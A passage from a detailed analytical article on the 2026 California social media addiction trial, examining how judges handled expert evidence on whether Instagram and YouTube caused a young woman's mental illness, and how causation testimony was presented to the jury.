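| Plausibility | A known mechanism could do the damage | Social media can cost teenagers sleep and encourage them to compare themselves with others | Almost any absorbing activity can cost them sleep |
| Coherence | The link fits with other established facts | Depression rose as smartphones spread, especially among girls | Youth suicide began rising before Instagram existed |
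| Experiment | Removing the exposure reduces the disease | People who cut back for a few weeks feel slightly better | The trials are short, and most of the participants are adults |
| Analogy | Similar exposures do similar harm | Gambling and gaming can be addictive | So far, neither diagnostic manual has extended the comparison to social media |

The strength of an association matters because a confounder is less likely to explain a strong one. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that a confounder could account for smokers' tenfold risk of lung cancer only if it was at least ten times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody could think of such a factor.

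The same reasoning does much less to rule out a hidden factor in the social media studies. Frequent users in the CDC's school survey were 35% more likely to report persistent sadness. To explain that difference, a hidden factor would need to be at least 1.35 times as common among frequent users and have a big enough effect on mood. Family conflict could easily meet that condition. Rausch's best example is a British study by Kelly and colleagues of 10,904 14-year-olds, in which girls who used social media for more than five hours a day had three times the risk of depression of girls who didn't use it. A hidden factor would have to be at least three times as common among the heavy users, which is harder to imagine but still plausible, given how unusual those girls are. Lembke concedes that the association may be weak in the general population and stronger in vulnerable groups.

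On consistency, Rausch cites an analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.12 between social media use and depression, with no difference between regions of the world. Sceptics cite the same analysis for an average correlation close to zero. Both figures are accurate, because the near-zero average combines depression and anxiety with outcomes on which heavier users did slightly better, such as social well-being. The correlation of 0.12 is the relevant figure for Kaley's case, though it accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in depression.

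As evidence of temporality, the one criterion a true cause must meet, Rausch cites a study by Primack and colleagues of 990 people aged 18 to 30 who initially weren't depressed. The heavier social media users were more likely to become depressed within six months, and the researchers found no sign that depressed people later used social media more. The study helps the plaintiffs, but its participants were adults. Lembke also points out that mental illness tends to begin slowly, so some of the heavy users may already have been getting worse when the study started.

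A dose-response analysis of 27 studies by Liu and colleagues found a 13% higher risk of depression for each extra hour of social media a day, which would compound to about 84% over five hours. But Lembke thinks a small amount of social media, unlike cigarettes, may be harmless or even good for teenagers. She compares it to alcohol. Moderate drinkers are healthier than non-drinkers, partly because some non-drinkers gave up when they became ill. Similarly, if teenagers who avoid social media include some who have no friends to message, comparing light users with them could make light use look better than it is.

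Lembke also counts some of the evidence under more than one criterion. For example, she cites the finding that heavier users do worse under both dose-response and coherence. The nine criteria can therefore look like nine separate pieces of evidence when there are fewer.

In her report for the plaintiffs, Twenge said all nine criteria were met. Lembke was more cautious, writing that specificity "may not be fully achievable" because mental illness has complex causes. Lembke has the better argument, although failing on specificity doesn't rule out causation. Smoking would also fail if specificity meant causing only one disease. Haidt and Rausch, who introduced her post, said they weren't using it to claim that anyone had definitively established causation.

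The companies complained that Twenge never explained how much weight she gave each criterion. Kuhl replied that an expert would need to do so if only some of the criteria supported her conclusion, or if her reasoning on some of them was unreliable. Twenge, however, had found that all nine supported it. Oddly, this means that an expert who admitted that the case for specificity was weak would have had to explain more than one who claimed support from every criterion.

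Twenge had never performed such an analysis before the litigation, and testified that she first learned about the method from Lembke's online post. Goldfield had last used it in graduate school. Kuhl held that researchers qualified to study social media and mental health are also qualified to apply the criteria in that field. That is reasonable, because knowing the research is harder than applying the criteria.

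A bigger difficulty is that there is no formula for applying the criteria, so two careful scientists can agree about every study and still disagree about the conclusion. Scientists argue most about this last step, from association to cause. *Garner* treats it as "informed judgment, not scientific methodology", and under *Sargon* a California judge may examine only the methodology, so this is the step the judge has the least power to review.

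### Objections that went to cross-examination

Kuhl rejected most of the companies' other objections because she thought they were about how much to believe the experts, and the companies could make those arguments at trial by cross-examining the experts.

The companies attacked the experts' use of cross-sectional studies. Kara Bagot, the child psychiatrist, agreed that no single such study could support a causal conclusion. Kuhl allowed her and the others to use these studies alongside other research, because the law lets experts consider a body of studies as a whole. She applied the same reasoning to Drew Cingel, who had cited a study of Icelandic adolescents. Its researchers had warned that they didn't know whether the link they found was causal, and that it might be too small to matter clinically.

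Mojtabai compared his method to a jigsaw puzzle, in which studies with different weaknesses fill in each other's gaps. The companies responded that a meta-analysis is only as good as the studies in it, and Kuhl accused them of misrepresenting Mojtabai's testimony. He had said that combining studies doesn't fix their limitations but does give a more reliable result than any one of them. This is true of chance errors, which tend to cancel out when they fall in different directions. The companies' objection holds for confounders that none of the studies measured, because averaging doesn't remove their effects. Mojtabai's method therefore works only if the studies have different flaws, so cross-sectional studies need to be considered alongside long-term studies and experiments.

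The companies weakened their charge of selective citation by repeatedly choosing poor examples. They accused Twenge of ignoring contrary research, but their example was the 2019 paper by Orben and Przybylski, which she had discussed in her report. They accused Dimitri Christakis of cherry-picking, but also of citing studies that disagreed with him. They said Eva Telzer had overlooked contrary literature but didn't name any.

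The plaintiffs had more success defending Goldfield, who had left out the National Academies report and one of his own earlier studies. He testified that he had read the report and disagreed with it, and the plaintiffs explained that his review covered only meta-analyses, which his earlier study was not. Kuhl accepted this. Goldfield also volunteered a reason for caution about the brain research. He said he had never seen an imaging study that linked social media to benign results, possibly because journals prefer not to publish studies that find nothing.

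The experts also focused on harm and said little about benefits. Kuhl saw nothing wrong with this, since the legal question was whether platforms can cause harm, and a product that helps many people can still harm others.

#### Different disorders in one analysis

The companies had a more serious complaint about experts who analysed depression, anxiety, eating disorders and other conditions together. They cited a 2023 federal decision about whether women who took acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy were more likely to have children with autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The judge in that case excluded the plaintiffs' experts, who had combined autism and ADHD with other disorders of brain development, saying that combining the conditions had "obscured instead of informing" the question of cause.

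Kuhl gave several reasons for not following that decision. It applied federal law, and the judge in that case had found many other faults. The acetaminophen plaintiffs also alleged two distinct disorders, whereas the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of emotional harm. Twenge testified that measures of mental health are highly correlated, so she could study them together as "psychological well-being".

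That doesn't quite answer the objection, because two things can be correlated and still have different causes. Tall people tend to be heavier, but an adult who eats more gets heavier without getting taller. Likewise, an experiment in which people feel a little happier after leaving Instagram provides hardly any evidence about body dysmorphia, one of the conditions Kaley described. Kuhl left it to the companies to point out that gap at trial.

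#### YouTube and the other platforms

Most of the experts gave opinions about social media in general, and the companies said these opinions proved nothing about any one platform. Christakis responded by comparing platforms to cigarettes and alcohol. He wrote that the US Surgeon General warns people about smoking without testing every brand, and that "light" cigarettes turned out to be no safer than ordinary ones. He thought platforms were similar enough for findings about one to apply to the others, particularly since the companies' internal documents showed them copying each other's most engaging features.

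Kuhl accepted that the platforms could be studied as a group because the companies hadn't produced evidence that the platforms were too different from one another. She cited an earlier case in which an expert had analysed table saws in general rather than the defendant's model. That court let him testify and left the manufacturer to argue that its own saw was different.

The cigarette comparison works reasonably well for Instagram and Facebook, which both have likes, comments, friends and an endless feed, but it is harder to apply to YouTube. Bagot admitted that people sometimes use YouTube in ways we wouldn't think of as social media, and for a child, watching a cartoon there is much like watching it on television. Kuhl concluded from Bagot's testimony that a plaintiff would have to show that her harm came from YouTube's social media features and not simply from watching videos.

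Mojtabai did cite some evidence about YouTube, but none of it comes close to showing that YouTube causes depression. One study found both good and bad effects on users' loneliness and mental health. In Instagram's internal research, 10% of the adolescents surveyed said they compared themselves unfavourably with others on YouTube. He also cited a Pew Research Center survey showing that many teenagers use YouTube almost constantly.

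The general research doesn't fill the gap, because much of it, including the CDC's survey and the brain study by Maza and colleagues, didn't cover YouTube specifically. Applying those results to YouTube depends almost entirely on Christakis's argument that the platforms work the same way. Kuhl said the companies could challenge the argument by cross-examining the experts and presenting their own evidence.

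#### Diagnosis and changes of mind

Lembke (2025) wrote in *Expert Report, Anna Lembke, M.D* that "recognized authorities" had accepted and validated social media addiction as a psychiatric condition. The companies objected that the diagnostic manuals don't list it. Kuhl compared the manuals to the cancer agency in *Garner*, whose silence hadn't stopped Salmon from reaching his own conclusion. An expert can reasonably believe in a condition before a manual includes it. But Lembke also claimed that others had accepted it, and the manuals' omission is good evidence against that claim.

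The companies also quoted the experts' own words against them, including Telzer's interviews and a 2024 paper co-written by Bagot, which said that many questions about social media and the adolescent brain "remain unanswered or incompletely understood". Bagot testified that her opinions had changed as researchers published more. Kuhl added that a paper about future research will naturally focus on what isn't yet known. She also thought that a contradiction mostly bears on whether an expert is biased, which jurors can judge for themselves.

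She took the same view of the allegation that Christakis wanted to promote the litigation. In *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis, M.D., M.P.H*, Christakis (2025) had certified that he owed the court an overriding duty of candour. Certifying this doesn't remove bias, but a biased expert can still write a sound review of the literature.

The companies damaged this part of their case by misquoting Telzer. They attributed a sentence to her in a YouTube video, but the plaintiffs showed that she never said it there, and the companies then explained that it came from her deposition. Kuhl wrote more than once that such errors did not inspire confidence in the companies' credibility. Her criticism of the companies' lawyers was deserved, but some of the scientific objections they handled badly were good ones.

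### The experts Kuhl limited

Lotte Rubaek, the one expert Kuhl excluded, is a Danish psychologist who leads a team that treats children and adolescents who harm themselves. She had sat on Meta's panel of experts on suicide and self-injury. The plaintiffs wanted her to testify that the design of social media could be a worldwide cause of the increase in self-harm.

Rubaek had written no expert report and had not systematically reviewed the research. She could describe how likes and follower counts encourage teenagers to post more, but the plaintiffs couldn't identify any method she had used to connect this to self-harm or suicide. Kuhl accepted that Rubaek could diagnose a patient and say what had contributed to that patient's injuries. But treating patients doesn't show whether notifications cause self-harm among young people in general, because a clinician sees the teenagers who became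 ill and not the many others who received the same notifications and stayed well.

The decision on Rubaek is the best evidence that Kuhl's test limited what experts could tell the jury. In that decision, Kuhl also put the burden on the plaintiffs, saying they had to show that Rubaek was qualified and that her methods were reliable. With most other experts, she rejected objections because the companies had failed to show that a method was unreliable.

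Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer, could testify about what he saw at the company and how features encourage excessive use, but he could not testify that platforms cause mental illness. Kuhl also let him describe the tests of Instagram's safety tools that he ran after leaving Meta, which had convinced him that the tools didn't work. No academic literature supported his method, but it was standard among security engineers, and his opinion was about engineering.

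Kuhl put narrower limits on other experts. Cingel, who studies communication and isn't a psychologist, could not define psychiatric diagnoses. Telzer could not base testimony on unpublished work if she had withheld data the companies asked for. Goldfield could not say that the companies "knew or should have known" of the risks to children, and Bagot could not give opinions about what they knew or intended, because neither had special expertise on those questions. The experts could still discuss internal company documents to explain their scientific opinions. But jurors had to decide for themselves what Meta and YouTube knew, which was one of the questions on the verdict forms.

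The ruling didn't settle whether each plaintiff also needed an expert on the cause of her own illness. At a hearing in October, a lawyer for the companies told Kuhl that only an expert could identify the medical cause of a physical injury, and that letting anyone else testify about it would be reversible error. According to Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025), Kuhl asked where the dividing line was, and if it could depend on whether a distressed person had seen a doctor. In her September ruling, she had noted that California juries can award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony.

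### The federal court's test

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the parallel federal litigation (MDL 3047) in the Northern District of California. She applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which is stricter on its face. Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion* (2026) explains that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). Amendments in 2023 emphasised that judges must check this themselves rather than leave it to the jury.

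The Northern District of California's *Case Management Order No. 8* records that the companies asked for early deadlines to identify the general causation experts in the personal injury cases and challenge them under the rule. They argued that one ruling on causation would be efficient because the issue was common to all of the cases.

The companies did little better than in Los Angeles. Gonzalez Rogers admitted much of the plaintiffs' general causation testimony, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026). The companies had raised the familiar objections that the experts relied on research about social media in general, read too much into it, neglected other explanations and didn't connect their opinions to particular features or harms. The firm's lawyers, whose article advises defence counsel, argue that the judge made the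 mistake the 2023 amendments to Rule 702 were meant to prevent.

Their complaint has some basis, because federal judges have used the same rule to exclude experts in comparable cases, as in the acetaminophen decision. In March 2026, a court in Gonzalez Rogers's own district excluded the plaintiffs' experts in more than 100 cases about baby food, after hearing three days of their testimony. According to the *Baby Food Lawsuit MDL Order Excluding Plaintiffs Experts* (2026), the plaintiffs blamed lead and arsenic in the food for autism and ADHD. But one rule can lead to different results when the evidence differs, so the contrast doesn't prove that Gonzalez Rogers applied it wrongly.

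It does suggest that the social media plaintiffs' success didn't depend on California's more permissive wording. Their experts mostly got through under both tests.

Gonzalez Rogers also ruled on experts in the first federal case due for trial, brought by the school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky. In February 2026 she refused to block six experts on the disruption and costs that social media allegedly caused schools (Eslinger, *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*, 2026). Their evidence concerned a different kind of harm from Kaley's, since a school can spend money on distracted pupils even if none of them is depressed.

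On 30 March, five days after Kaley's verdict, Gonzalez Rogers excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reported that the companies' experts could not testify at the trial that social media isn't harmful to children. Kuhl's September ruling had dealt only with the plaintiffs' experts. According to Law360's *In re*, a timeline of the litigation, the companies settled with the school district in May. No jury therefore heard the federal case without the excluded opinions. In July Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude a damages expert for 29 states that were suing Meta, Law360 reported.

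### Rulings for the second Los Angeles trial

In July 2026 Kuhl was preparing for a second trial, in a case brought by a Florida minor known as R.K.C. On 8 July she settled disputes about expert evidence, punitive damages and whether lawyers could reuse executives' testimony from one trial in the next, as Daily Journal's *LA Judge narrows evidence disputes before 2nd social media trial* (2026) reported.

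Six days later, Kuhl barred Snap from using parts of a late expert report. The expert's extra analysis went beyond the user account data Snap had recently produced, and it left R.K.C.'s lawyers too little time to respond properly. According to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026), she still allowed the account data but restricted the opinions that Snap's and Meta's experts could give about them. The ruling was based on fairness between the parties, not on whether the analysis was scientifically sound.

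Account data can matter a great deal to specific causation because they can show when a teenager opened an app and for how long, while most of the survey research had to rely on people's own estimates. But the data can't show what was happening at home at the time. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported that by late September, lawyers in the next group of cases were arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

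## How the evidence was presented to the jury

Kaley's lawyers seem to have called only a few of the experts whom Judge Kuhl had cleared to testify. Press accounts describe testimony from Anna Lembke, the addiction specialist; Kara Bagot, the child psychiatrist; and Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer, who could not give an expert opinion on mental illness. The main accounts don't mention Jean Twenge, Eva Telzer, Dimitri Christakis, Ramin Mojtabai, Gary Goldfield or Drew Cingel as witnesses. But most of what the public knows about the testimony comes from journalists, not transcripts, so one of them may have appeared on a day that reporters covered briefly.

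Kuhl had given each side 40 hours, according to Fox Business' *Judge blocks Meta from introducing 'exaggerated' claims in social media trial* (2026). After Bagot's fourth day of testimony, Kaley's lawyers had less than six hours left. They ran out of time before calling Kaley's mother, so they read jurors part of her deposition, as Beige Luciano-Adams of The Epoch Times reports in *Plaintiff Rests, Defense Begins Presenting Evidence in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Much of the published detail about the experts comes from her coverage of the trial.

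### Lembke on addiction

Lembke began testifying on 10 February, right after opening statements. She explained to jurors her "4 Cs" and her account of how the brain adapts to repeated surges of dopamine. She compared the prefrontal cortex to a car's brakes and said it isn't fully developed until about 25. According to the Daily Journal, she also said nobody had asked her for an opinion on Kaley. Her testimony was therefore about general causation, and jurors needed another witness to connect it to the plaintiff.

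The plaintiff's addiction expert said the platforms' algorithms and eight other features, including infinite scroll, frequently addict vulnerable young users (Swift, 2026, *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial*). She said notifications trigger cravings, and that Instagram stories, which vanish after 24 hours, make people check more often for fear of missing out. She relied on published studies for her further claim that addiction harms mental health (Clough, 2026, *Stanford Prof Tells Jury Studies Confirm Social Media Addiction*).

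Jurors heard some figures that were much higher than those in the large surveys. Lembke said that about 40% of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic, which used to treat mostly alcohol and drug problems, now come with social media addiction. Patients at an addiction clinic don't represent teenagers in general. Bagot, an investigator on the American ABCD Study, said that 25% to 30% of its nearly 12,000 participants were addicted, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*. The WHO-backed survey found only 11% with problematic use, which is a looser category. ABCD researchers measure addictive use with questionnaires, so Bagot's figure can't be a count of diagnosed patients.

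Lembke also prepared jurors for the evidence of Kaley's therapists. She said that people with a social media addiction rarely recognise it themselves, and that a therapist without training in addiction may spend the sessions looking for underlying reasons (from Fox Business' *Stanford psychiatrist testifies in California trial*). This is plausible, since doctors miss drinking problems for the same reason, but it makes her theory harder to test. If lack of training explains any therapist's failure to notice an addiction, almost nothing in Kaley's records could count against the diagnosis.

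In cross-examination, a Meta lawyer challenged Lembke's honesty and brought up the graphic sex scenes in vampire romances she had read. The lawyer may have been returning to an argument from her deposition, that her criteria would classify any keen reader as an addict. The published accounts don't show whether the lawyer also asked a better question, about the lack of studies of dopamine release.

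### Kaley's account of her use

Kaley took the stand on 26 February. She had started watching YouTube at 6, for videos about a children's game called Animal Jam, and had posted more than 200 videos of her own by the age of 10. According to *Young Plaintiff Testifies in Landmark Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), she testified that at 9 she was sneaking out of bed at night to scroll through Instagram. By the time her mother found out three years later, Kaley had 15 Instagram accounts and used the extra ones to like her own posts. Her heaviest day of use was 16 hours.

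She testified to many of the signs that Lembke had described. She said the limits she set for herself never worked. She went to the school bathroom to check notifications, which gave her a "rush", and she panicked when she couldn't see who had liked her posts. She kept using YouTube when people bullied her there, because being off it bothered her more.

No report says that Kaley took the nine-question Social Media Disorder Scale. Based on her story, she would plausibly have answered yes to at least five questions, those about withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, regular arguments, deception and serious conflict at home. Five met the scale's original cut-off. But the questions cover the past year, and Kaley was 20 and in the middle of a lawsuit when she recalled what she had done as a child. Three of the five answers also depend on her mother having objected to her social media use.

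The plaintiff said her anxiety began at about age 9 and depression followed. At 13 she was diagnosed with social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder. She testified that she had not had the feelings linked to body dysmorphia before she used social media and filters (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial*). Her lawyers unrolled a nearly 35-foot banner of photos she had posted on Instagram, and she said almost all had a filter. They also played a video in which she celebrated passing 100 YouTube subscribers, then apologised for her "ugly appearance".

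The video and a note by her therapist at the time are useful because neither depends on her memory. The therapist recorded that she broke down crying when another pupil posted pictures of her without a filter. Both show that her distress about her looks was linked to being seen online, but not whether filters caused the distress or whether she used them because she already disliked her face.

Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones cross-examined Kaley mostly about her family. Jones played recordings of Kaley's mother screaming at her, and suggested that an absent father and a neglectful mother might explain Kaley's anxiety and depression. Kaley said the recordings lacked context and that she had often posted exaggerated versions of their fights to get attention. She would not call her mother's behaviour abuse or neglect today, but she agreed that her mother had been physically and emotionally abusive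 around the sixth grade, when Kaley was harming herself.

Jones pointed Kaley nearly 20 times to a 2025 deposition that conflicted with her answers. Many of the questions were about whether something a relative did had affected her mental health. In the deposition she had often said it had, but she now tended to say it had affected her little or not at all. She told jurors she might have misspoken in the deposition. A patient's own view of what made her ill is weak evidence of cause, and Kaley's had changed within about a year in a way that helped her case.

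### Bagot's diagnosis

Bagot connected the research to Kaley. She said Kaley's behaviour was "very classically addiction on its face", and that the medical records contained all the criteria for social media addiction even though nobody had written the term. She theorised that YouTube had prepared Kaley for addiction to other apps. She compared YouTube to a machete clearing a path through a jungle, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*.

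Bagot separated the cause of the addiction from the cause of Kaley's other disorders. She attributed the addiction to social media use alone, not to family trouble, friendships or schoolwork. Once Kaley was addicted, Bagot said, those stresses and her use made each other worse, like a snowball rolling downhill.

The second half of that opinion is easier to defend than the first. A child with trouble at home has a reason to look for comfort on a screen, and Lembke had told the same jury that it would be natural for a child who felt unsupported or suffered verbal abuse to turn to something soothing. It is hard to see how Bagot could rule out that influence on Kaley. Kaley's case didn't require Bagot to rule it out, because a company can contribute to an addiction that an unhappy home made more likely.

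Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt cross-examined Bagot for two days. He said she had spent only a few hours with Kaley, while other professionals had spent hundreds, and that she was the only doctor who had read the records and found an addiction. He also said she had never diagnosed social media addiction in an adolescent patient. Bagot replied that she avoids the word with children because it carries a stigma. Her reply explains her choice of words with patients, but not why a specialist in adolescent addiction had never made the diagnosis.

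Schmidt suggested that abuse, neglect and abandonment by Kaley's parents might be responsible for her illness, but Bagot resisted this explanation (Clough (2026), *Meta Atty Gets Pushback From Therapist In Social Media Trial*). Bagot argued that the addiction had caused friction between Kaley and her mother (Clough (2026), *Social Media Addiction Fed Girl's Conflict With Mom, Jury Told*). If Bagot was right, social media led to depression partly through some of the family conflict, and treating that conflict as a rival explanation would understate the harm from social media.

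Kaley's testimony partly supports this. She said most of the fights with her mother were about her phone, but that the yelling on the recordings was mostly about chores. Her phone use also can't explain her father's absence. The conflict at home probably had several sources, and no witness could say how much there would have been without Instagram.

### The clinicians who treated her

Jurors heard from three clinicians who had treated Kaley, in addition to the psychiatrist whom each side had hired.

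| Clinician | Contact with Kaley | Diagnosed social media addiction? | Role of social media in her illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Burke, therapist | About six months in 2019 | No | A contributing factor |
| Alison Pratt, family therapist | Five years from 2020 | No | One of several contributing factors |
| Thomas Suberman, psychiatrist | Two and a half years from 2020 | No | "Some part", but not most of it |
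| Kara Bagot, for Kaley | A few hours | Yes | Caused an addiction that worsened her other disorders |
| Sonia Krishna, for the companies | A three-hour interview | No | None in her diagnoses |

Kaley's lawyers called Burke, a therapist, who said that what happened online could "make or break" Kaley's mood. Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist's testimony*, a Reuters report, says that Burke regarded social media use as a contributing factor. But she had no opinion on whether Instagram had caused Kaley's anxiety and body dysmorphia, according to the Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media addiction not recognized diagnosis*. These views are consistent, because a therapist can believe that social media played a part without knowing which app did, or how.

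A Meta lawyer spent about three hours on Burke's session notes. The notes described in-person bullying, stress at school and family problems. They contained few references to social media, and most of those were about Kaley feeling that she had a place there, which she didn't feel at home, at school or among her peers. Meta could present this as evidence that social media benefited her, but it also fits the plaintiff's account, because a girl who feels she has a place only online has a strong reason to stay there.

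Pratt and Suberman appeared in recorded depositions. Pratt listed toxic family relationships, academic and social struggles, cyberbullying, the pandemic and social media. In her notes from January 2021, she recorded several reasons for Kaley's low mood and didn't mention social media. In April, Kaley was having panic attacks and named both social media and her family. Suberman said social media was not the "through line" of her problems. He had mainly treated her for conflicts with her mother, her sister and her peers, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial*.

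The companies used this testimony to show that other things mattered more, and it is good evidence of that, but not that social media didn't matter. Meta's statement that no therapist had identified social media as "the cause" was accurate only because of the word "the", since all three had said it played some role. Suberman, whom the defence had quoted in its opening statement, ended up supporting a modest version of Kaley's case.

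Kaley testified that she never raised overuse with her therapists because she thought they would tell her to quit, so their records may understate the problem. Lembke's explanation, that therapists without the right training overlook addiction, is less convincing because, according to Fortune, Schmidt told jurors that three of Kaley's providers believed social media addiction existed but had not diagnosed her with it or treated her for it.

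Two staff members from Kaley's high school gave depositions for the defence. They remembered disciplinary incidents and difficulties at home but did not recall social media being an issue. One of them, a counsellor, called her "a very likable young lady", which did not fit easily with the plaintiff's account of debilitating social anxiety. But a school counsellor has little chance to see how a pupil uses her phone at night.

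### Krishna and the coping argument

In press accounts, the companies' main medical witness was Sonia Krishna, a child and adolescent psychiatrist from Texas. She agreed that Kaley had gone through a period of heavy use but denied that it was an addiction or had impaired her. She said Kaley had attended school every day. She attributed Kaley's anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia to other causes, including genetic risk, a volatile family, bullying and learning disorders that clinicians had diagnosed as early as kindergarten (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*).

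Krishna argued that teenagers who overuse social media are usually coping with another disorder, and that the compulsive use tends to go away once she treats that disorder. She pointed out that Kaley's grades improved in high school when the school addressed her learning disabilities. If treating the other disorder reliably ended the compulsive use, that would be good evidence that the use was a symptom. But Krishna was describing her impressions of her own patients, much as Lembke had described hers.

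She also said that Kaley's anxiety began before her social media use, which would make reverse causation more likely. That claim depends on whether YouTube counts as social media, which Krishna's clients denied. Anxiety that began at 7 would have come after Kaley started using YouTube but before she started using Instagram. The published accounts don't give the age Krishna meant.

Lanier attacked Krishna's expertise and independence. She had no fellowship in addiction, charged $1,000 an hour and had attended strategy meetings with the defence lawyers. He read out part of her interview with Kaley, in which Krishna asked whether trouble with friends and school had led Kaley to look for friends on social media. He accused Krishna of feeding Kaley the idea that social media was a coping mechanism. Krishna replied that she had also asked many open-ended questions.

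Even if that question was leading, the coping argument doesn't depend on it, because Pratt had said independently that Kaley sometimes used social media to cope. But an activity that begins as a comfort can turn into an illness of its own, as when people start drinking to cope with grief and become alcoholics. The plaintiff's witnesses said this had happened to Kaley.

Krishna's boldest opinion was that Kaley's mental health would have been the same without the platforms. She conceded that online bullying might have affected Kaley but classed it as content and said it played no part in the diagnoses. Nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram, and the three clinicians who knew her best all thought social media had made some difference. Bagot was equally absolute about the family's role in the addiction, and the people who had treated Kaley took a position between Krishna's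 and Bagot's.

The lawyers put the same disagreement to jurors in their closing arguments. Schmidt said the evidence did not show that Kaley's life would have been meaningfully different without Instagram. Lanier said addiction had worsened whatever problems she already had, and that he wasn't claiming social media was the only cause. The two arguments involve different comparisons, since a girl who would have become depressed in any case might still have been much less depressed without Instagram.

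### YouTube's separate defence

YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, argued that YouTube is a video service like Netflix, which people mostly watch on their televisions. Besides the average of 29 minutes a day, he cited smaller averages of 4 minutes and 9 seconds for autoplay and 1 minute and 14 seconds for Shorts, the vertical videos with an infinite feed. He said users could turn off or adjust all the features Lanier had criticised. He also told jurors that about 10,000 pages of medical records contained a single reference to YouTube, which was to a video Kaley used to help her sleep when she was anxious.

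The averages are little help in understanding the years that mattered most, because they covered only the previous five years, from when Kaley was about 15, and YouTube launched Shorts only in 2020. KFI AM 640's *Jury Notes In Social Media Addiction Trial Focus On Plaintiff's Father* (2026) reports that, by YouTube's own account, her use had peaked when she was 8. The three clinicians who gave evidence treated her from 2019 onwards, at least five years after that peak, so it isn't surprising that their notes don't discuss it.

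Li had a better argument from the decline. Kaley said she "just kinda lost interest" in YouTube, and Li called it a toy she had picked up and put down. Lembke and Bagot did not describe addiction that way, though addicts do sometimes stop without treatment. Li also said Kaley had denied under oath being addicted to YouTube. At trial, Kaley said she believed she had once been addicted to it. Both statements could be true if her denial was only about her use at the time.

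Bagot's machete theory addressed this problem by allowing the addiction to move from YouTube to Instagram. But the same history would also fit a child who outgrew one app and joined another because her friends were there. Li also challenged Bagot with a 2020 lecture in which she had said that YouTube seemed to have a "net positive" effect on children because it didn't require social validation. He argued that the gateway theory depended on social validation.

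Li's point was fair about YouTube in general but weaker about Kaley. She had posted hundreds of videos, begged for subscribers and opened accounts to like her own posts, so her use of YouTube did involve other people's approval. His point would apply much better to a child who only watched cartoons there. He also noted that Kaley's early court papers made no claim against YouTube. Her lawyers added that claim months after the original suit. The delay is better evidence of how they built the case than of whether YouTube harmed her.

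### Company research and internal messages

Kaley's lawyers showed the jury many internal documents. Most were evidence of what the companies knew, which mattered for the failure-to-warn claim and for punitive damages. Few could help show that the platforms made anyone ill.

| Evidence | What jurors heard | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta staff messages | An employee called Instagram "like a drug" and staff "basically pushers" | Knowledge; a remark by an employee doesn't measure harm |
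| YouTube documents | Staff described the goal as "viewer addiction" | Knowledge and intent |
| Meta records on beauty filters | The company kept them although staff feared they could harm young people | Knowledge |
| Meta diagram of a feedback loop | Distress leads to compulsive use, which adds to the distress | Mainly knowledge; on causation it is a hypothesis |
| Project Myst, a Meta survey | Children who had been through trauma or stress were more vulnerable, and parental controls made little difference | Both, but weak on causation |
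| Survey that Béjar helped oversee | Many Instagram users reported bullying | Knowledge; mostly about content |
| Meta research from 2018 | A researcher disputed claims of social media addiction | Both; the defence presented it |

In his opening statement, Lanier emphasised Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. He said it found that children who had experienced "adverse events" were particularly vulnerable to addiction. If so, Meta had reason to think that a child like Kaley was at higher risk. The finding is ambiguous about cause, as is the academic research on earlier illness, because trauma could be a vulnerability, a confounder or both.

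The result on parental supervision is also hard to interpret. Parents often impose rules after they notice a problem, so a survey could find as much compulsive use in strict families as in lax ones even if the rules helped. The finding still mattered to the question of warnings, because if Meta believed its parental controls made little difference, it had less reason to rely on them as protection.

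Béjar testified about a 2021 survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users. *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that 60% of them said they had been targets of bullying in the past seven days. That figure is surprisingly high, and it may apply to only some of the respondents or include people who had seen others being bullied. The survey also had no comparison group of people who didn't use Instagram. Because bullying consists of what other users write, Section 230 limited what Kaley could recover for it.

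Béjar's more relevant evidence was about how the design features work together. He said an algorithm learns what holds a user's attention, and notifications bring her back after she leaves. Instagram had once shown people a notice when they had seen all the new posts from the past two days, but later dropped it. Meta's lawyers responded that he had averaged only three hours a week as a consultant between 2019 and 2021 and knew little about the company's later safety work. He and Brian Boland, another former Meta executive, both agreed that they didn't think Meta had intentionally designed its apps to hurt teenagers.

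Brook Istook, an expert on social media safety, testified for Kaley that both companies played down risks and made it hard for parents to supervise their children. Her evidence concerned the failure to warn, not medical causation. The defence responded with a deposition from Kristin Hendrix, a former Meta research director, who said the company had introduced break reminders and a night-time quiet mode because of its own research.

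#### Addiction or problematic use

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, accepted that people could have "problematic use" of the app, by which he meant spending too much time on it, but not a clinical addiction to it. He compared being "addicted" to social media with being "addicted" to a Netflix show, according to Engadget's *Meta really wants you to believe*.

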